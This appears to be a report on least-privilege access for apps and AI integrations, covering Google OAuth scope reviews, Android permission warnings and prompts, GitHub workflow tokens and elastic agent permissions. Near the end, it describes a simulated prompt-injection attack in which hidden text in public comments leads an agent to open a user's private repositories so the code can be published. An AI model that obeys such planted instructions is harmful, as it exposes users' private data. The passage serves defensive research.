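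For a company with paying customers, $675 a year is a modest bill. A three-month delay could do more damage, particularly to a start-up with only a few months of money left. Google exempts tools for personal use and those an organisation builds for its own staff, and products that need only drive.file avoid both the fee and the restricted-scope review. The fee and delay mainly burden small companies whose products have to read mail or whole collections of files, as many AI assistants do.

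Google has a conflict of interest because it decides which outside products may read Gmail while its own assistant, Gemini, competes with them. Gemini is part of Google's service, so Google doesn't have to persuade an outside reviewer that Gemini needs access to the mailbox. This doesn't prove that Google uses the review process against competitors. Its approved uses include AI summaries, and slow reviews could just as easily come from a shortage of reviewers. Comparing approval times for Gemini's direct rivals with those for other products of similar risk would be a better test, but Google has not published the data.

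OpenAI's rules affect competition more openly. Under them, plugins should offer something that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, don't already do. A company with a better mail summariser could therefore have trouble getting into the directory, even if it requested less access than ChatGPT's own Gmail connection. OpenAI also lets only developers with whom it has an established relationship use a separate server address for each business customer.

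Anthropic doesn't charge for a listing and, according to its partnership rules, doesn't offer anyone a faster review. Its automated checks let small developers in quickly but provide less assurance about what a connector will do with its access.

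## Which interventions narrowed access

An intervention can lead developers to request less access, lead users and employers to grant less, or remove unused access. Developers add and drop permissions all the time, so to tell whether an intervention worked, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. For instance, Google's restriction on access to text messages and call logs coincided with a 98% fall in the number of apps with that access, but Google published no comparison group.

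For most changes to account access, companies have announced a new setting but published nothing about its effect. Better comparisons exist for a warning that Google sends to Android developers and for Android's run-time prompts.

### A warning to Android developers

In August 2017, Google began warning Android developers when their app requested a permission that hardly any similar apps requested. The warnings appeared in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (2019), by Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google, explains how Google chose which permissions to flag and how developers responded.

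The system first finds an app's peers. Google trained a language model on each app's name, category and description, and on records of which apps people clicked on after viewing it. The model places every app in a mathematical space where apps with similar functions are close together. Gmail's nearest neighbour was another email app, at a distance of 0.41, while a messaging app was 0.68 away and a chess app 0.85. An app's peers are its 150 to 200 nearest neighbours.

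At first, Google sent a warning only if fewer than 1% of an app's peers requested the permission. In September 2018, it raised the threshold to 3%. For a group of 200, this raised the maximum number of peers that could request the permission without preventing a warning from one to five.

The warning told developers that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that unnecessary requests "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". That gave developers a commercial reason to respond, so a more neutral notice might achieve less. Developers could ignore it, but it came back with the next version of the app.

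By the end of February 2019, Google had warned 15,645 developers about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. Peddinti and colleagues compared these apps with two groups that received no warning:

| Group | Number of apps | Removed at least one permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned about an unusual permission | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Had an unusual permission, but no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
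| Had no unusual permission | More than a million | 9% | 0.3 |

Google's blog post about the warning system, *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020), reports that nearly 60% of warned apps removed permissions but omits that 45% of unwarned apps did too. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the warning raised the share of apps that removed permissions by 14 percentage points, or about 2,700 apps.

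Developers mostly removed permissions that Google had not flagged. They dropped 5,725 flagged permissions, or 20% of those flagged, and 45,866 others. Even if each of the 5,725 came from a different app, at most 30% of the warned apps dropped a permission named in the warning. At least another 29% dropped only permissions that the warning didn't name.

Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning prompted developers to review their whole list of permissions. That would explain why developers removed, on average, one more permission from warned apps than from similar unwarned apps. But developers also drop permissions for ordinary reasons, such as replacing a library, so some of these removals would have happened anyway.

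The response also varied by permission. Developers removed 65% of the flagged requests to see which accounts were on the phone, but only 7% of the flagged requests for the camera. Some developers who kept a permission will have had a feature that their peers lacked, so the ideal removal rate is below 100%.

### Why the groups were not equivalent

The warning appeared in the Pre-Launch Report, which Google produces for developers who submit their apps for testing. The 12,000 unwarned apps came from developers who do not receive that report, so Google did not choose at random which developers to warn.

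Developers who test their apps this way may release updates more often, and only an update can remove a permission. They may also be more careful in general. Either difference would make the warning look more effective than it was. Google also announced the system in a blog post, and some unwarned developers may have read it and trimmed their requests, which would make the warning look less effective than it was. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points.

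The 9% figure is a much worse comparison. By Google's own measure, those apps had nothing unusual to remove.

Google could have measured the warning's effect by withholding it from a random half of the apps it flagged, and it could still run that test. Peddinti and colleagues recommend controlled experiments to compare different versions of the warning.

### Where peer comparison fails

Like any comparison between similar apps, Google's warning can't detect a permission that a whole category requests unnecessarily. Peddinti and colleagues acknowledge this problem for permissions that more than 97% of peers request, but their rule also misses unnecessary permissions that far fewer peers request. In a peer group of 200 email summarisers, if six request permission to send mail, any other that requests it would avoid the warning.

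The low threshold keeps false alarms rare, which matters because developers who receive too many mistaken warnings may stop reading them. But it also limits the system to catching unusual requests, such as a torch app that requests access to the user's calendar. The excess access in Google Workspace add-ons is mostly of a more common kind, since about 40% of the add-ons could delete data but had no feature that did so.

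### Asking while the app is running

Since Android 6, which came out in late 2015, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running. A developer who expects refusals has a reason to request less. However, the change applied only to apps that targeted Android 6 or later, and Google gave developers about three years to update their apps.

Mayya and Viswanathan (2019) used this grace period as a natural experiment in *Delaying Informed Consent*. They tracked 13,599 popular apps from April 2016 to March 2018 and recorded when each switched to run-time prompts. They matched 2,628 apps that switched with 2,628 that had not, based on similar ratings, sizes, download numbers and functions. Comparing how each group changed over the same months removes the effect of anything that influenced all apps alike.

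A permission counted as essential if more than 75% of the apps in the same narrow category requested it. After switching, apps requested 6% fewer non-essential permissions than their counterparts. The average had been about 2.7 per app, so the drop amounts to one fewer permission for every six apps. Requests for essential permissions did not change measurably.

The drop is small, but it occurred where the prompts should have an effect. Developers apparently kept the requests users would expect and cut some that users might refuse. The main weakness is that developers chose when to switch, so a team already tidying up its app might have adopted the prompts and trimmed its permissions at the same time.

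The 75% test is also crude. If 70% of navigation apps request a permission, the test classes it as non-essential, even for an app that needs it. And like Google's warning, the test would fail to flag an unnecessary permission that nearly every app in a category requests.

### How developers avoided the prompts

The apps that asked for the most non-essential permissions tended to be the last to switch to the version of Android that limited permissions. Mayya and Viswanathan found that the developers of these apps had not been slow to adopt the previous version, which had no such limits. The researchers conclude that many developers delayed to keep the broader access.

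*Intra-Library Collusion* (2017), a study of a different set of apps, found a similar pattern. About 60% of the apps did not yet support run-time prompts, and developers had updated 64% of those since Android 6 came out. Developers had therefore updated nearly two in five of all the apps while keeping the old permission system. Some may have had other reasons for keeping it, such as the work of handling refusals.

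In the published version of their study, Mayya and Viswanathan (2025) report that apps lost downloads and received lower ratings when they delayed. Apps that carried advertising were more likely to delay, which suggests that their developers valued the data more than the lost users.

Apps that switched in the first year dropped an average of about 0.10 non-essential permissions, while those that switched later dropped about 0.18. The 2019 version of the study attributes the difference to users, who had learned by then to refuse permission requests. But the later apps had requested more permissions to begin with, so they had more to cut.

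A long grace period therefore weakened the intervention most among the apps where it was most needed. A platform that introduced narrower email scopes could expect the same result unless it set an early deadline for existing products.

### What users refused

Run-time prompts also let people install an app and still refuse some of its requests. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), 157 participants accepted 84% of requests over six weeks. The larger study by Cao and colleagues found almost the same rate a few years later.

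So about one request in six no longer led to access. That figure probably overstates the reduction, because under the old system some people would have decided not to install an app after seeing its list of permissions. Neither study followed the same users before and after the change.

Android 10's option to allow location access only while using the app seems to have had a bigger effect. Cao and colleagues had participants on both older and newer versions, which permits a rough comparison:

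| Of every 100 location requests | Before Android 10 | On Android 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 15 | 17 |
| Allowed only while using the app | Not available | About 55 |
| Allowed at any time | 85 | About 28 |

Adding an option between yes and no to Android's prompt cut the share of requests that led to unrestricted access by about two thirds. The refusal rate barely changed, so most people who chose the new option would apparently have granted full access if Android had offered only yes or no.

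Only 11% of the participants had Android 10, and people with newer phones may differ from the rest. The gap is so large that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

Google's ordinary Gmail consent screen has no option to let an assistant read mail only while it is open.

### Tick boxes for Google scripts and add-ons

In 2025, Google extended its tick boxes for individual scopes to products built with Apps Script, its scripting tool. Before this, users had to grant every requested scope or none. The change began with unpublished scripts, and in November Google (2025) announced that it would also cover published web apps and Workspace add-ons. A user can now give a script access to their spreadsheets but refuse it access to their forms.

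Google has not published figures on how many people untick any boxes, so the effect is unmeasured, but there are three reasons to expect it to be modest.

The new screen applies only to new grants. People who had already authorised an add-on keep the access they gave it, and see the tick boxes only if that authorisation ends and they have to consent again.

Tick boxes also don't let users grant only part of a scope. Wan, Yan and colleagues inspected 50 over-privileged add-ons, and only 12 had requested a whole permission they didn't need, which a user could now untick. In most of the others, unticking the excessive scope would also disable a feature.

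Developers can also undo much of the user's choice over which scopes to grant. Google suggests that they may stop a script from running if the user has not granted every scope. An add-on that does this makes users either grant every scope or go without it.

Google could measure the effect from its own records by comparing the share of requested scopes that users granted to the same add-ons before and after the change. A fall in that share would show that users had used the tick boxes, and a later fall in the number of scopes requested would show that developers had responded.

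### Site controls and file pickers

Chrome lets users limit an extension to particular websites, or to pages where they click its icon, even if the developer requested access to every site. This substantially restricts an AI assistant that could otherwise read the user's bank account and mailbox. But there appear to be no published figures on how many people use the setting or how much access it has removed.

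In the study of phone permissions by Cao and colleagues, users made only 8% of their permission decisions in the settings menu, and 40% of those were withdrawals. This means that users went into the settings to take a permission away in only about 3% of all decisions. A control that users have to look for will probably narrow access less than one that appears when an extension first asks for access.

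With a file picker, the product opens a window that the platform controls and gets access only to the document the user selects there. Google Drive offers this through the drive.file scope. A picker also makes consent easier to understand, because the user chooses a file they recognise instead of judging a description of a scope.

No before-and-after study seems to have measured how much file pickers have narrowed access. Offering a narrower scope is probably not enough by itself, since around two thirds of Workspace add-ons asked for access to all of the user's files anyway. Developers also have to know about the narrower scope and build their products around it.

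### Taking back unused permissions

Android 11 and later versions withdraw sensitive permissions from apps the user has not opened for a few months. If the user returns to the app, it has to ask again. Google later brought the feature to older versions of Android.

The rule limits persistent access based on whether the person has used the app, so an app can't keep its access by staying active in the background. Google's six-month limit on refresh tokens depends instead on whether the token has been used.

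Google does not appear to have published how many permissions this rule has removed, how many people later granted them again, or how many apps no longer worked as their owners expected. The number of people who granted permissions again matters most for judging how much the rule inconveniences users. If nearly everyone who returns to an app restores its permissions, the rule has caused a small inconvenience in exchange for months without unnecessary access, and the inconvenience is even smaller if people rarely return.

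A similar rule with a 90-day limit could have ended access for at most 47% of the apps connected to accounts in Material Security's records, the share with no recorded use in that time. Some of those may be apps that people use only once or twice a year.

For an AI integration, the platform would first have to decide what counts as use. An assistant that emails a summary every morning may be useful to someone who never opens the assistant itself. Google could ask that person every few months whether they still want the summaries, and end the assistant's access if they don't answer.

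### Moving the decision to administrators

In 2025, Microsoft changed a default for business accounts so that employees have to ask an administrator before giving an outside app access to the organisation's files and sites. Administrators can still choose a different setting.

A rule like this on Google Workspace would have sent the Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant to an administrator before Context.ai received any access. The administrator might have refused, asked for narrower permissions, or approved the request without much thought.

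Microsoft has not published a comparison of grants before and after the change, so its effect on access is unmeasured. The number of requests that employees could no longer approve would be a poor measure, because an administrator may approve an app for the whole organisation at once, giving it access on behalf of people who would never have connected it. A fair comparison would count the accounts and files that outside apps could reach in organisations that adopted the default and in similar ones that kept their old settings.

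The default also creates work for administrators. If they receive hundreds of requests, they may begin to approve them as automatically as users of coding agents do. To know whether the extra step has any effect, organisations would need to record how often administrators refuse or narrow requests.

### Read-only tokens on GitHub

When GitHub runs a workflow, a script that automatically tests or publishes code, it issues a token that expires when the job ends, so little access persists. The token's scope has been the problem, because for years GitHub let it change the repository by default.

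The best-known evidence of excess access is that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows were found to be over-privileged. That figure measures how many workflows kept the default permissions. Only about 900 included the field that sets a workflow's permissions, and 62% of those limited the token to reading. The researchers did not test whether each of the others needed write access, and some clearly did, because the sample came from repositories where workflows had made changes on GitHub. The 99.8% figure is therefore strong evidence that developers leave defaults alone, but weaker evidence of how much of the access was unnecessary.

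In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made workflow tokens read-only by default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Existing organisations kept their settings, and their new repositories inherit them. A company that joined GitHub in 2019 could therefore create a repository today that still gives workflows permission to write.

GitHub had a practical reason to exempt existing users. In an article about a tool for finding the right permissions, GitHub warns that a read-only setting may break workflows that already work, and that it is easy to miss a permission in a complicated workflow. For the same reason, few developers are likely to change the setting themselves while their workflows still work.

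Studies since the change have found plenty of excess, but none of them isolates the new default:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, examined the 2,000 most popular public repositories that use workflows. It reported that 93% had at least one workflow with too much access. Popular repositories tend to be old, so the new default would not have applied to many of them.
- *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows still left out the permissions field. That is well below 99.8%, which may mean that more developers now set permissions themselves. But the samples differ, and under the new default a workflow without the field can be read-only.
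- Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, classed 46.3% of 12,915 jobs as over-privileged. (A job is a group of steps within a workflow.) They counted a job if any of its steps would receive a permission that only another step needed.

Moazen and colleagues assumed that each developer had granted exactly what the job needed, so the 46.3% would be the same under either default and can't be evidence that GitHub's change worked. The excess they found comes from GitHub's rule that all the steps in a job share one set of permissions.

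The Palo Alto figures also aren't quite consistent. The company reports that 80% of projects set no permissions and that 86% of those had too much access, compared with 36% of the projects that did set them. Together, these figures imply that about 76% of all projects had too much access, not 93%, so the company may have counted the groups in different ways. The gap between 86% and 36% suggests that setting permissions helps, although developers who set them are probably more careful in other ways too.

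A better test would compare new organisations' repositories from shortly before February 2023 with those from shortly after. Outsiders could run this test on public projects, since Palo Alto Networks was able to read the actual permissions from workflow logs. GitHub changed the default on a particular date and only for new organisations, so a sudden drop in write access at that point would be good evidence that the new default caused it.

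### Data protection by default in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 25 requires organisations to process by default only the personal data necessary for each purpose, which is, on its face, a legal version of least privilege.

Some evidence suggests that privacy law affected app permissions. Cao and colleagues cite a study of Android apps in the United States, South Korea and Germany, which found that policy changes in line with new privacy laws, including the European one, influenced the permissions that apps used. Cao and colleagues don't say how large the effect was, and the finding concerns privacy law in general. No study appears to have isolated the effect of Article 25 on the access that apps or AI integrations request.

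It would be hard to isolate the effect of any one change using Android data from 2018, because several happened that year. Google's grace period for run-time prompts was ending, the Play Console warning reached more apps from September, and Google announced its restriction on text messages and call logs in October. An app that requested fewer permissions at the end of the year than at the start could have been responding to any of these.

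Comparing European apps with others would help only a little, because many developers publish a single version worldwide. A developer in California who reduced permissions to comply with European law would have reduced them for Americans too, so the comparison would miss part of the law's effect.

Article 25 may also be a poor fit for unused access. It governs the data an organisation processes, so a company could argue that it complies as long as its product never uses the extra permission, even though someone who stole the token could still use it. A regulator could take a stricter view, but a developer who has to request drafting and sending permissions together can reply that Google defined the scope.

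### Permissions that expire with the task

Because an agent's tasks change, several proposals would give it access for one task and then revoke that access. MCP's step-up authorization grants the access but doesn't revoke it.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan uses part of a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions use more of the budget and expire sooner. With their example settings, an agent could borrow permission to read a repository for up to 60 minutes and permission to change one for up to 20.

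The agent sees these prices before it chooses what to do, and can save part of its budget by returning a permission early. In the example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build. It borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for another six while it makes the repair. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

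The example also includes an attack in which the agent, while summarising public comments, finds a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent opens eight private repositories before the budget runs out, and the system then revokes its access to all of them. The budget slows the attack but doesn't prevent the agent from reading the code. A fixed rule stops the agent from publishing the code by forbidding it to combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out.

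Expiry is therefore a weak defence against theft that takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. They accept that their rule would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

These figures come from a short simulation with settings the researchers chose for illustration. They have not yet tested the idea with a working agent. They propose a trial with four groups of agents: one given no information about privilege, one told to use as little as possible, one shown the prices, and one shown the prices and held to a budget that the system enforces. The trial would measure how often agents chose excessive tools, how long they held the extra access and how many tasks they finished. An agent that stayed within its budget by abandoning its tasks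 would not count as a success.

Some results exist for GitHub workflows, which are simpler than agents. *Granite*, a permission system, gives each step of a job only the permissions it needs, and only while that step is running. Moazen and colleagues first had it record which permissions each step used, then had it block all others.

Ten test attacks, in which a compromised step misused permissions meant for another step, all succeeded under GitHub's usual system and failed under Granite. In 42 over-privileged jobs, an average of six steps had write access and only one needed it, so Granite could remove write access from about 83% of those steps. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite.

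Granite also ran 39 of 48 real jobs without trouble. Eight of the others failed with or without it, and it blocked one by design. Because Granite was only observing the jobs during this test, enforcement could still break a job that takes an unusual path and needs a permission Granite has not recorded it using.

This risk would be greater for an agent. A workflow repeats much the same steps each time, so an earlier run is a good guide to the permissions it will need. But a user can ask an email assistant, for example, to do something it has never done before, and the system would then have no earlier run to work from.
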